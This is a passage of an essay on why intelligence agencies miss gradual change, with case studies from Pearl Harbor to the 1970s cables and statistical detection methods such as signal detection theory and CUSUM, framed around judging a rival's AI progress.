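# Why intelligence analysts miss gradual change, and what this means for judging a rival's progress in AI

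## What strategic surprise is, and how gradual change differs from a sudden attack

A strategic surprise is a development that overturns a government's main planning assumptions and for which it is unprepared. The best-known examples are military attacks, such as the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian assault on Israel in 1973. For several decades, scholars wrote mostly about such attacks. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, notes that researchers now pay more attention to slower and less direct threats, and count those as strategic surprises too.

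A slow development can leave a government just as unprepared. A rival's navy grows by a few ships a year, or its laboratories gradually narrow a technical gap, and officials who read about every step at the time discover later that the balance has moved. Governments now face this problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Washington and Beijing each want to know whether the other is gaining an advantage, but the evidence arrives as a long run of model releases, chip purchases and test scores, many of them public and few of them decisive alone. Officials in either government may also make the opposite error, mistaking a rival's ordinary progress for a commanding lead and spending money or taking risks to counter a nonexistent threat.

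### The vocabulary of warning

A warning is a judgment that a threat is forming, passed to someone who can act on it. Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, writes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a warning is useless if it exists only in the analyst's mind. The decision-maker has to receive it, know that he has received it, and trust the people behind it enough to act. Proctor (2024) found that practitioners use the word more loosely, to mean a mission, a kind of communication or a mindset.

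Suppose a government wants to know whether a neighbor is enlarging its submarine fleet. A satellite photograph shows a new covered dock at the naval yard. If the dock is for submarines, the photograph is a signal, which is information that correctly points to the development in question. Boasts in the neighbor's press, a defector's second-hand rumor and pictures of a similar dock for tankers are noise, which is irrelevant, ambiguous or misleading information. Signals and noise can look much the same when they arrive.

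An indicator is an observable fact, such as the number of submarine hulls under construction, that analysts choose in advance because it should change if a threat is growing. Grabo writes that American agencies began compiling indicator lists in the late 1940s, after a series of Cold War threats, the main one being the Soviet blockade of Berlin. A baseline is the earlier state against which analysts compare a new reading, such as the size of the fleet last year or ten years ago. The choice of year can determine whether the new reading looks significant.

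A false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist or is much smaller than stated. False alarms are hard to count. Ikani repeats an old observation from the warning literature that most successful warnings look like false alarms, because a government that heeds one in time may prevent the event. Anyone who judges warnings only by whether the event took place will therefore count some of the best ones as false alarms.

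### How an estimate comes about

The work begins with collection: satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports, and open sources such as newspapers and technical journals. Analysts in the separate agencies sort this material and keep what they think they may need. Some of it nobody ever uses. When an official asks a large question about a rival, the US agencies draw on these holdings to write a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *National Intelligence Estimates*, a background guide that describes the process as of about 2008, gives the sequence:

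1. A senior civilian or military official or the chair of a congressional committee requests an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council starts one itself. The Council is a group of senior experts who report to the Director of National Intelligence, and the Director authorizes the work.
2. The Council's officer for the subject writes terms of reference, which set the key questions, the division of the drafting and the timetable. The agencies comment on them.
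3. A lead drafter writes the text, and the Council reviews it.
4. Experts in the agencies comment on the draft, and their representatives meet to coordinate it.
5. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources and removes doubtful ones.
6. The agencies' experts read the final draft, and the Council often adds a summary of outside opinion.
7. A board of senior representatives from the agencies approves the estimate, which then goes to the requester, the president, senior policymakers and the relevant members of Congress.

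In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the Cold War estimates, writes that the 1962 estimate on Cuba went through much the same steps: planning, research by the military and State Department intelligence staffs, drafting, and a "painstaking" round of interagency meetings. Kent (1975) also lists formal dissents, post-mortems to identify gaps in the intelligence, and validity studies. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, abolished Kent's former office in 1973. According to *Breaking the ONE* (2022), the process had been under debate since 1960.

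Agencies can coordinate an estimate and still get it wrong. U.S. agencies finished their October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in under three weeks, and a Senate committee later found that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the intelligence or lacked support in it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of the committee's findings, analysts relied on an assumption that Iraq had such weapons and had no human sources inside the country to correct them. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question in a footnote. The estimate was a false alarm with serious consequences, and the agencies rely on the same procedure to detect slow change.

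The procedure has some further weaknesses when change is slow. Drafters answer the questions in an estimate's terms of reference, so if nobody asks how far a rival has come in fifteen years, they have no particular reason to work it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that estimates deal with foreign developments and are not "net assessments", studies that compare US and foreign capabilities. Yet judging whether a rival is gaining an advantage requires that comparison. The time horizon can also be short. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the agencies' public yearly survey published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers threats "primarily during the next year", though its introduction says that near-term work may head off greater threats later.

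The National Intelligence Council is responsible for longer-term analysis. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments, which reduced the number of papers that bring the agencies' views together. The Jerusalem Post ran the article as *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*. The CIA says that it "participates fully". In another version of the article, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official says that the CIA has begun to co-author some of the assessments again. Two former officials and a serving one also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid judgments at odds with the White House's views. These sources are anonymous and did not say which subjects the analysts avoid, so we don't know whether this affects analysis of China or AI.

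### An event with a date, and a sum without one

An analyst who fears a surprise attack has to predict an event that will happen on a particular day, while the attacker hides the preparations and its leaders may not yet have decided whether to attack. Grabo describes reports that arrive faster than anyone can check them, many of which can be neither confirmed nor refuted, and superiors who want a conclusion today because tomorrow may be too late. When the day comes, everyone learns whether the warning was right.

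Gradual change differs on nearly every one of these points. Most of the facts may be known, since a state finds it much harder to hide its long-term direction than the date of an attack. Grabo observes that nations rarely even try to conceal their long-range objectives. But no single fact is alarming. The analyst has to add the facts up and the government has to act on the total, and either can fail to do so even when every report is accurate. For example, if a force grows by 8 percent a year, each annual report correctly shows a modest rise over the previous year, but after ten years the force has more than doubled.

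Gradual change also sets no clear deadline for a warning. James Wirtz, whose study of the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam Ikani cites, pointed out that a warning loses its value after a certain point because defenders need time to mobilize. The same must be true of a rival's slow gains, since a shipyard or a chip factory takes years to build and a government warned too late cannot make up that time. After an attack, everyone can see that the deadline has passed, but during a gradual change it can pass unnoticed, and there may never be a date when events prove the estimate wrong.

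Gradual change differs from a sudden attack in degree. In Grabo's experience, most crises have roots deep in the past, and early indications may arrive months or even years ahead, so the warning analyst also has to piece together evidence over time. She thought the best judgments came from people who had followed the material for a long time, and she complained that analysts under pressure could not go back to their files and had to rely on memory for information only days or weeks old. Memory is a much worse guide to what a rival could do ten years ago, particularly if someone else had the analyst's job then. Even so, Grabo treated slow trends as a minor part of her subject. By "warning intelligence" she meant chiefly warning of military action, and she thought specialists could mostly continue to analyze trends in newer problems such as economic shocks and the drug trade.

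### Shifting baselines, creeping normality and creeping crises

In a one-page 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how people lose track of the total size of a gradual change. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later losses from that point. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk again, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. If a fish population falls by 1 percent a year, a scientist with a thirty-year career sees it shrink by about a quarter. After three such careers in succession, some 60 percent of the fish are gone, but no scientist has recorded a loss of more than about a quarter.

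A shifting baseline is a reference point that people reset to recent conditions, so they lose sight of the total change since the start. This can happen even when measurements are accurate and people are willing to face facts. In principle, the remedy is to go back to the old records. Fisheries scientists now often reconstruct early catches for this purpose, though old anecdotes about plentiful fish can mislead too. Pauly argued for the idea without testing it, but other researchers have since tested for baseline effects. Intelligence analysts resemble Pauly's succession of scientists in that they change posts every few years and write each estimate with the last one at hand. This resemblance is a reason to check whether their baselines also shift, but it doesn't show that they do.

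Creeping normality, a term Jared Diamond used in *Collapse* (2005), means that people accept a large change because it arrives in small steps, when they would have objected to the same change all at once. Diamond used the idea to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees. He suspected that the forest shrank so slowly, over decades, that no single felling stood out. His account of the islanders' state of mind was conjecture, so it is weak evidence. Writers often confuse creeping normality with a shifting baseline, in which people no longer know the starting point and would be startled to see it. An old chart would correct that mistake, but it might not counter creeping normality, because people may already know the starting point and have stopped minding the change.

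The story of the frog that sits still while its water slowly comes to a boil is a metaphor. It is not evidence of how governments behave, though speakers often use it that way.

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, shifted the focus from perception to politics. They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, shows itself in precursor events, gets varying amounts of attention, and meets an inadequate response from the authorities. The definition includes both how much damage the threat could do and how many people are paying attention, which can change independently. It builds on an older classification of crises by how fast they begin and end. A hostage-taking or a missile standoff begins and ends quickly, while a creeping crisis begins and ends slowly, with occasional outbursts.

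Boin and colleagues' example of Dutch organized crime shows that detecting a threat is not enough to make politicians act on it. Experts had warned for years about the drug trade and its growing violence, but politicians made it a priority only after a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a crown witness, outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. Boin and colleagues also describe a trap in which officials deal successfully with a symptom, attention moves elsewhere, and the underlying threat resumes its growth. They offer a working definition and a list of research questions, including why early warning so often fails to produce action. Their examples are threats that had already erupted or that experts already feared. Slow threats that faded by themselves would not have been included, so the examples cannot show how often a creeping threat deserves alarm.

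### Three failures that look alike afterwards

When a slow change catches a government unprepared, critics tend to call it an intelligence failure. That phrase covers at least three things. The agencies may have missed the change, detected it but underrated its size, speed or importance, or reported it about right only for nobody to act.

Ikani uses slightly different categories. She grades warnings from full success to complete failure on three dimensions: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were receptive. Non-detection and underrating both belong to the first, analytical dimension. Failure to act can fall under either of the other two, because a warning may get lost in the bureaucracy or reach people who are indifferent to it. She wants grades because a single verdict of failure can lead to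 the wrong reform. For example, more satellites may help an agency that did not see the change, but they won't help one that saw it and compared it with the wrong year, or a minister who already had the warning.

Her account of Ukraine shows that one government can act on a warning that another sets aside. Before the invasion of February 2022, US agencies gave detailed warnings, and the Biden administration accepted them. The French and German governments heard repeated American warnings but remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false alarm over Iraq twenty years earlier. The invasion was an attack on a particular date rather than a gradual change, but the French and German response shows that an exaggerated estimate can make governments doubt warnings about other subjects years later.

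Telling the three failures apart requires documents from the time, because in hindsight every slow change looks as if somebody should have seen it. If the agencies did not detect the change, their files will contain no report of it. If they underrated it, the files will contain a figure or forecast that a historian can compare with what proved true. A failure to act is the hardest to establish, because it requires a dated warning with a known recipient and evidence of what the recipient did with it. Even evidence that officials did nothing does not prove a failure, because by Ikani's standard officials who weigh a warning and reject it on its merits have been properly receptive. They may have judged that the response would do more harm than the threat.

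## Theory from the study of surprise attacks

Most theory about strategic surprise begins with a work of history, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter studied documents from 1941 to find out why American officials, who could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, did not foresee the raid on Hawaii. She concluded that they had plenty of relevant information but far more irrelevant information, and that the relevant pieces stood out only after the attack. Later writers kept her account of signals lost in noise and added reasons why people misread the signals they do notice.

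### What Washington knew in 1941

American code-breakers solved Japan's main diplomatic cipher in 1940 and gave the decoded messages the cover name MAGIC. Piacine (1997), an Air Force intelligence officer, wanted to know whether his own profession deserved the blame. His paper, also titled *Pearl Harbor*, arranges the most important messages by date. The table lists some of them, with the reasons why none clearly identified Hawaii as the target.

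| Date in 1941 | Japanese message | Why it was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| September 24 | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate to report ships in Pearl Harbor by location, using five areas | Japanese agents sent similar reports from Panama, the Philippines and the US West Coast |
| November 5 | Tokyo orders its Washington embassy to have an agreement signed by November 25 | It concerned the negotiations and threatened nothing |
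| November 22 | Tokyo extends the deadline to November 29, after which "things are automatically going to happen" | It named no place and no military action |
| November 30 to December 2 | Tokyo orders embassies and consulates in many cities to destroy codes and code machines | It suggested a break in relations, with Britain as well as the United States |
| December 7 | Tokyo orders the Washington embassy to deliver its final reply by 1 p.m. | Most officials expected an attack in Southeast Asia |

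Anyone who reads the messages in order can see the urgency mount, but hardly anyone could read them that way in 1941. Outside the translation sections, MAGIC went to about nine people in Washington, including President Roosevelt, three cabinet secretaries and the heads of the Army and Navy. A courier brought the messages in a locked briefcase, waited while the official read them, and took them back for destruction. Piacine points out that these readers could not check trends or compare one week with another.

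The commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, saw less. The decoding machine meant for Pearl Harbor went to London, and the summaries they had been getting stopped in July 1941 and resumed only in the first week of December. No central office combined the material either. That April, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, had moved the job of judging Japanese intentions from naval intelligence to his war planners, whose chief had neither the training nor the time for it. Piacine therefore blames commanders and their arrangements more than intelligence.

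The noise had several sources. Reports from Europe contained more frequent and more specific warnings of danger than reports from Asia did. Navy intelligence officers thought Tokyo had asked for ship locations to shorten the consulate's messages, since the Japanese navy had asked for shorter reports before. American listeners tracked Japanese aircraft carriers by their radio traffic and lost them just before the attack, but this was ambiguous because it had happened often. Kimmel later testified that the carriers' location had been uncertain on 134 days in the preceding six months, spread over 12 separate periods.

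Wohlstetter stressed that there had also been good evidence for the wrong interpretations. She wrote that people forget the noise first after the event, and the signals then seem clearer than they ever were. Piacine's comparison has this problem too, because he collected the messages that researchers consider most important, and they choose those messages knowing what happened on December 7. His comparison shows that a reader with the right messages could have seen that war was near, but an official in 1941 would first have had to know which messages to compare.

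### Schelling and the poverty of expectations

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked in the White House, wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book. He shifted the emphasis from sorting messages to the range of dangers that officials consider. In the passages that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces, he calls Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a government that was very well informed and fully expected trouble. He argues that officials were so busy with the obvious Japanese moves that they failed to hedge against the one Japan chose.

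Schelling thought that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A danger they have never seriously considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is unlikely and see no need to consider it seriously. He therefore worried less about a lack of skill in reading signals than about "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few threats that may be "familiar rather than likely". He thought this was hard to cure because the planners whose views count are busy with budgets, allies and public debate, all of which seem to require a few vivid and simple dangers.

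Expectations can be comfortable as well as narrow. A declassified CIA article, *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, describes how some American experts on Japan argued before the war that Japanese liberals were the last hope of restraining the militarists, and that the United States would ruin this hope by provoking them. Someone who believed this could treat almost any Japanese advance as another reason for patience.

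Schelling advised considering a wide range of contingencies, but the list of conceivable dangers is endless, and each one that analysts add gives them another chance to raise a false alarm.

### How old beliefs absorb new facts

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why more signals may not help. In "Hypotheses on Misperception" (1968) and a 1976 book, he argued that people fit new facts to what they already believe about another state. He thought this could be reasonable, because few facts have a clear meaning alone, and an analyst who dropped a well-supported view at every odd report would be wrong more often. The error comes when an analyst uses a belief to interpret an ambiguous fact and then counts that fact as further support for the belief.

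Jervis later studied the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian Revolution of 1979. Analysts believed that the Shah, Iran's ruler, would use his army if protests seriously threatened him. Because he was holding back, they inferred that the threat was not serious, so almost nothing short of his fall could have shown them they were wrong. The same kind of reasoning can also lead analysts to exaggerate a threat. Those who assumed that Iraq possessed banned weapons could read a lack of evidence as proof that it was hiding them well.

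Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, applied this idea to gradual change in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts. He claimed that people absorb information into their existing view more easily when it arrives in small pieces than when they see it all at once. Jervis had proposed almost the same thing in 1968. An analyst forms a picture of a rival early, often from thin evidence. Each later report conflicts with the picture only a little, so the analyst explains it away or makes a small adjustment, then judges the next report without revisiting the earlier explanations. If the same reports arrived together, the conflict would be much more obvious and the analyst would be more likely to reconsider the whole picture.

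Suppose a neighbor's navy builds one more submarine than expected every year for ten years. Each time, analysts find a harmless explanation, such as an export order or the early replacement of an old boat, and consider it 80 percent likely. Each judgment may be reasonable, but if the explanations are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11 percent. An analyst who deals with one submarine at a time never has to make that calculation. Analysts can in principle combine weak signals as they come in, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the decision to warn of an attack this way.

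Heuer added that an analyst new to a subject sometimes notices what colleagues have overlooked for ten years. Grabo preferred long experience. They may both be right, because a newcomer has no old explanations to defend but doesn't remember where the rival started and may take the present level as normal, while a veteran knows the starting point but has explained away every step since. Either would do better with the whole record on one page. Much of Heuer's evidence came from laboratory studies of perception rather than measurements of analysts at work, so his claim is plausible, but his book does not establish how large the effect is in an intelligence agency.

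Ephraim Kam, who had served in Israeli military intelligence, extended the argument from individuals to groups in *Surprise Attack* (1988). He examined why conceptions persist, meaning the broad assumptions about an enemy's intentions and abilities that analysts use to interpret each report. Colleagues in an office usually share a conception, so when they consult one another, they agree and become more confident without any new evidence. Once an agency has put a judgment in writing, it also has a reason to keep it, because changing it could damage the agency's reputation.

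An assumption that Israelis still call "the conception" misled their military intelligence in 1973. It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal that autumn, analysts who believed this could classify the movement as an exercise. Egypt had held exercises there and had called up and released reservists repeatedly during the year. Each call-up that ended quietly made the next one look more ordinary, and Egypt prepared for its sudden attack partly by shifting the baseline in this way.

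### Why Betts and Handel expected failures to continue

Richard Betts, a political scientist, doubted that agencies could prevent surprise by using better training and procedures to correct biased thinking and poor organization. In "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978), he argued that decision-makers make the most serious errors more often than collectors or analysts do, and that every reform creates a problem of its own. An agency that always assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks, but it will waste money on false alarms until people stop listening to its warnings. An agency can also appoint a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, but if the advocate objects to everything, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual.

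Betts expected reform to reduce the number of failures only modestly, and he thought governments should also prepare to survive a wrong estimate. Wohlstetter had ended her book with similar advice to accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. Betts's claim that failures are inevitable is hard to test, because it is consistent with both another failure and a long run of successes. His argument is more useful as an account of trade-offs. It implies that anyone who recommends greater sensitivity to a rival's gains should also say how many extra false alarms would be acceptable.

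Michael Handel, who studied the 1973 war, described several paradoxes that make warning difficult. The riskier an attack seems, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky. An alert that deters an attack can also look like a false alarm. In May 1973 Israel responded to Egyptian preparations with an expensive partial mobilization, and no attack came. Israeli leaders could not tell whether the alert had deterred Egypt or had been unnecessary, and the experience made another mobilization harder to justify in October. Handel also thought the distinction between signals and noise was of little use before an event, because analysts who cannot yet tell which reports are true have to treat all of them as noise.

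### Weak signals and selected cases

Ariel Levite disputed the starting point of this literature in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He argued that Washington had lacked good signals about Pearl Harbor, so there was no need to explain how officials had missed them. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when the US Navy could read enough Japanese naval traffic to learn of the plan and ambush the attacking fleet. On this comparison, the quality of the information decided the outcome.

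The record of 1941 gives Levite considerable support. MAGIC was diplomatic traffic, and Japan's diplomats did not know the navy's plans. Piacine rejects the view that intelligence failed, yet he too concludes that neither the intercepts nor the agents' reports contained a direct indication of an attack on Hawaii. But Midway is an imperfect comparison, because the two countries had been at war for six months and American commanders already expected Japan to attack somewhere. By then the signals were better and officials were more receptive, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much each change contributed.

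Another problem is that most scholars study attacks that succeeded. Suppose a historian finds alarming reports in the files before each of ten attacks. If similar reports also arrived in nine out of every ten months in which nothing happened, an analyst could have learned very little from them. A study of failures alone cannot detect this because it leaves out the quiet months. It also cannot show that a fixed belief or a divided bureaucracy causes surprise, because it excludes any cases in which governments with the same faults gave good warning.

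Erik Dahl tried to correct this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by including attacks that governments had prevented. He concluded that general warnings are common but rarely enough on their own, and that officials act when they receive precise, tactical information and trust it. Such comparisons are also biased, because agencies are more likely to keep successes classified than failures.

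### Searching the cables of the 1970s

Wirtz, a scholar of the Tet Offensive, coined the phrase "First Law of Intelligence Failure" for the common belief that the files always contain sufficient signals before a failure. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested this belief on US State Department cables about Iran and Afghanistan. The cables start in 1973 and end with the fall of the Iranian monarchy in February 1979 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, the researchers had about 31,300 cables on Iran and 14,200 on Afghanistan. They treated 1973 to the mid-1970s as a period of success, because officials had rightly raised no alarm.

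A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar lists. The team then ran two searches.

- To find a signal in the noise, they looked for outliers, meaning cables whose content differed sharply from that of other cables in the same 90-day window. They repeated the search with nine combinations of settings and kept the cables that at least three combinations had picked out.
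- To test whether analysts could have "connected the dots", they calculated the average content of each 30-day period and how widely the cables varied around it. They then looked for change points, the dates at which either measure shifted abruptly.

Outliers did not cluster before the two crises and were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period. Some of the early ones look prophetic, such as cables from 1974 and 1975 about instability in the Afghan government and growing Soviet influence over its army. But the government did not collapse in those years, so an analyst who predicted a collapse then would have raised a false alarm. Several of the Afghan outliers close to the invasion were optimistic about Soviet restraint, and one strong outlier concerned the trade in dried apricots.

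Change points became more frequent as the crises approached, more clearly for Afghanistan than for Iran, but the shifts were no larger than earlier ones. Kern and colleagues conclude that the cables' content evolved gradually and that analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous information. They infer that sufficient signals are not always available before a failure.

Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. It shows fairly well that unusual diplomatic cables were no rarer in the years when nothing happened, a comparison that studies of failure leave out. They reasoned that the First Law would hold if outliers and change points were equally common before successes and failures. Yet if unusual cables are just as common in quiet years, an analyst cannot use their number as a warning, whether or not a few of them contained real signals. The team also calls the number of outliers unequal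 in one place and the ratio of signal to noise roughly constant in another. They ran no significance tests, because they could not say when success had turned into failure, and they judged the patterns largely by eye.

The method is also poorly suited to finding slow change. The first search compares each cable only with others from the same few months, so its baseline moves forward over time. If reports of Soviet influence had grown a little more serious every month for six years, each cable would have resembled others sent around the same time, and few would have counted as outliers. The second search compares longer periods but looks for abrupt shifts. To measure gradual change, a researcher would have to compare the cables of 1979 directly with those of 1973.

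### Applying the theory to gradual change

Wohlstetter saw that slow change was a separate problem. *A Slow Pearl Harbor*, a 2005 opinion article by James Johnson and Robert Zarate in the Washington Examiner, describes her 1979 essay and a later manuscript on "slow Pearl Harbors", in which each change "seems innocent enough" but the changes together can amount to a disaster. Her example was Britain in the 1930s, when Germany used arms agreements to slow British rearmament and broke them in small, ambiguous ways to speed up its own. Hindsight had been too clear at Pearl Harbor, but she observed that even hindsight remains unclear after each small step in a slow change, and that people can argue endlessly about the total.

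Most of the facts about a gradual change may be in plain view, so the distinction between signals and noise matters less and Levite's objection is weaker. It is still unclear what the rival intends and whether the growth will continue. Better collection may not answer either question if the rival's leaders have not decided what to do.

The claims of Jervis and Heuer apply more directly, since they concern what people do with a series of small discrepancies. The handling of MAGIC illustrates the problem. Its readers were capable and had true information, but they saw it in installments and had to return each one. Modern analysts can keep their files, but an analyst who only asks what has changed since the last report is in much the same position. The theory gives a reason to expect such an analyst to miss gradual change. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nearly all the evidence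 for it comes from attacks.

Analysts who notice a gradual change can be misled into expecting it to stay gradual. Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, maintained that the United States had seen the crisis in Afghanistan coming long in advance because Soviet involvement grew slowly and unmistakably. Analysts had followed that growth and expected it to continue at the same pace, but in December 1979 the Soviet Union sent in more than 30,000 troops at once. Kern and colleagues recount that scholars still disagree on whether to call this a failure, since the agencies correctly predicted the direction of Soviet involvement but misjudged its scale. The belief that a change will be gradual can become a conception in Kam's sense and leave analysts unprepared for a jump.

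Betts's trade-off between missed threats and false alarms also applies to gradual change, but the consequences of a false alarm can last longer. A government that mobilizes against an expected attack can send its reservists home after a few weeks, while one that answers a rival's slow rise with new weapons or a crash program commits itself for years, and the rival may respond in kind. Wohlstetter recommended a proportionate countermove to each small change, which limits the harm from any single mistake. But a long series of small responses to a misjudged threat could still add up to a large response, and the government might overlook its own cumulative change just as it overlooks its rival's.

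Selection bias is a worse problem for slow change than for attacks. A failed or abandoned attack sometimes leaves plans and troop movements for historians to find, but they rarely name or study a rise that levels off. Johnson and Zarate offered Iran's nuclear program as a possible slow Pearl Harbor. The Washington Examiner article reported an assessment that Iran would be within "a few months" of a nuclear explosive once its enrichment plant at Natanz resumed operation. The plant resumed work in 2006, and ten years later Iran still had no bomb. The concern was reasonable and the small steps were real, but no one in 2005 could have known from the steps alone where they would end.

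## Formal models of detecting slow change

Jervis and Heuer explained how analysts can misread a series of small discrepancies, but they did not say how to calculate when such a series has become good evidence. Statisticians and engineers developed ways to do this for radar operators, factory inspectors and doctors. A few invented numbers can show how these methods work and how much an analyst loses by comparing each reading only with the last one.

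### Sensitivity and the threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of the military problem of finding aircraft on radar. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, McClelland (2011) recommends the theory to intelligence agencies because it separates how good the evidence is from how cautious the analyst is. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes a real threat from harmless activity. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the analyst raises an alarm.

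The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Analysts who guess have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero. The table shows what an analyst with a d′ of 1 can achieve.

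| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.3% | 16% | 84% |
| Moderate | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 50% | 84% | 16% |

An analyst who relaxes the threshold misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms, and is no better at telling threats from non-threats. Only better evidence or better reasoning can reduce both errors. If d′ were 2, the strict threshold would catch half of the threats instead of 16 percent.

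McClelland suspects that agencies move their thresholds after a famous mistake. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a miss, and the false alarm over Iraq's weapons soon followed. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The next year the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. These two pairs of events are weak evidence, but in laboratory experiments people do shift their thresholds when the consequences of a miss or a false alarm change. An agency blamed for overlooking one rival's rise may therefore exaggerate the next rival's.

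Even a sensitive test produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. McClelland imagines a company that tests 1,000 employees for drugs, of whom 20 are users. The test catches 95 percent of users and flags 5 percent of the others, so it flags 19 users and 49 non-users. Only 28 percent of those flagged are users. An agency that watches many foreign programs, few of them dangerous, should also expect mostly false alarms.

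Calculating an agency's d′ requires a record of its hits and false alarms. McClelland searched recent unclassified National Intelligence Estimates and found that they relied heavily on words such as "could", which are too vague to score. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the intelligence agencies had made limited use of signal detection theory, probability theory and decision analysis.

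### Comparing with the start or with last year

Suppose a rival's military strength starts at a known 100 and rises by 4 each year. Analysts get one reading a year, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. They want to know whether the rival's strength is growing, and they will accept a false alarm in 2.3 percent of the years when it isn't.

One team compares each reading with the previous one. Both readings contain errors, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the team sets its alarm at twice that, a rise of 14.1. The real rise is only 4 a year, so the alarm has about an 8 percent chance of going off in any year. A second team compares each reading with the known starting strength and sets its alarm at 110, which gives the same false-alarm rate. In year 3 the rival's true strength is 112, and this alarm has about a 66 percent chance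 of going off. On the year-5 reading, the chance is 98 percent.

Besides its patience, the second team has the advantage of knowing the starting value exactly. In the last column of the table, the starting value is also a single noisy reading, which removes this advantage and increases the rise needed to trigger an alarm to 14.1.

| Year | True strength | Alarm against last year's reading | Alarm against the known start | Alarm against a noisy starting reading |
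|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 8% | 34% | 19% |
| 3 | 112 | 8% | 66% | 38% |
| 4 | 116 | 8% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 8% | 98% | 80% |

The team that resets its baseline every year has the problem Pauly described as a shifting baseline. Its d′ stays at about 0.6 whether the rival has grown by 8 or by 80, while the d′ of the team that knows the starting point reaches 2.4 in year 3 and 4 in year 5.

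There are still good reasons to use a recent baseline. A fixed baseline needs readings that remain comparable over the whole period. Suppose the rival isn't growing, but a new satellite makes every later estimate of its strength 5 too high. The chance that a reading passes 110 rises from 2.3 to 16 percent, so the fixed-baseline team will probably raise a false alarm within a few years. The year-to-year team is affected only in the year the satellite enters service.

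Public health officials face the same choice when they monitor daily counts of illness for outbreaks. The C1 rule in the US Centers for Disease Control's Early Aberration Reporting System compares today's count with those of the previous seven days. *FluBreaks*, a study of influenza warnings, notes that a shorter baseline protects such alarms from seasonal change. But cases from a slow outbreak soon enter the baseline and make the next day's count look normal. The C2 rule therefore leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the current day, as *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness* describes. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* used a ten-day gap and filtered suspected outbreaks out of the baseline.

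Australian disease records suggest that detection rules work better when they compare new data with a longer baseline. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared several rules on data from Western Australia, all set to give a false alarm on roughly one day in 200. One rule detected 87 percent of the outbreaks with a 7-day baseline, 93 percent with 14 days and all of them with 28 days. Another rule, C1, detected 53 percent. Epidemiologists' opinions determined what counted as an outbreak, and the outbreaks developed over days or weeks, so the percentages themselves do not apply to a rival's growth over decades.

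### Adding up small excesses

A fixed baseline still wastes information if analysts look only at the latest reading. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s for quality control, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the reading in year t, m is the baseline mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S_t is the running total, which starts at zero and never falls below it. Analysts raise an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of 0.5 standard deviations for k and 4 standard deviations for h. The baseline mean here is m = 100, and the same measurement error as before gives k = 2.5 and h = 20. The table applies the rule to seven readings of a rival growing more slowly than the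 first.

| Year | Reading, x_t | x_t − m − k | Running total, S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −4.5 | 0 |
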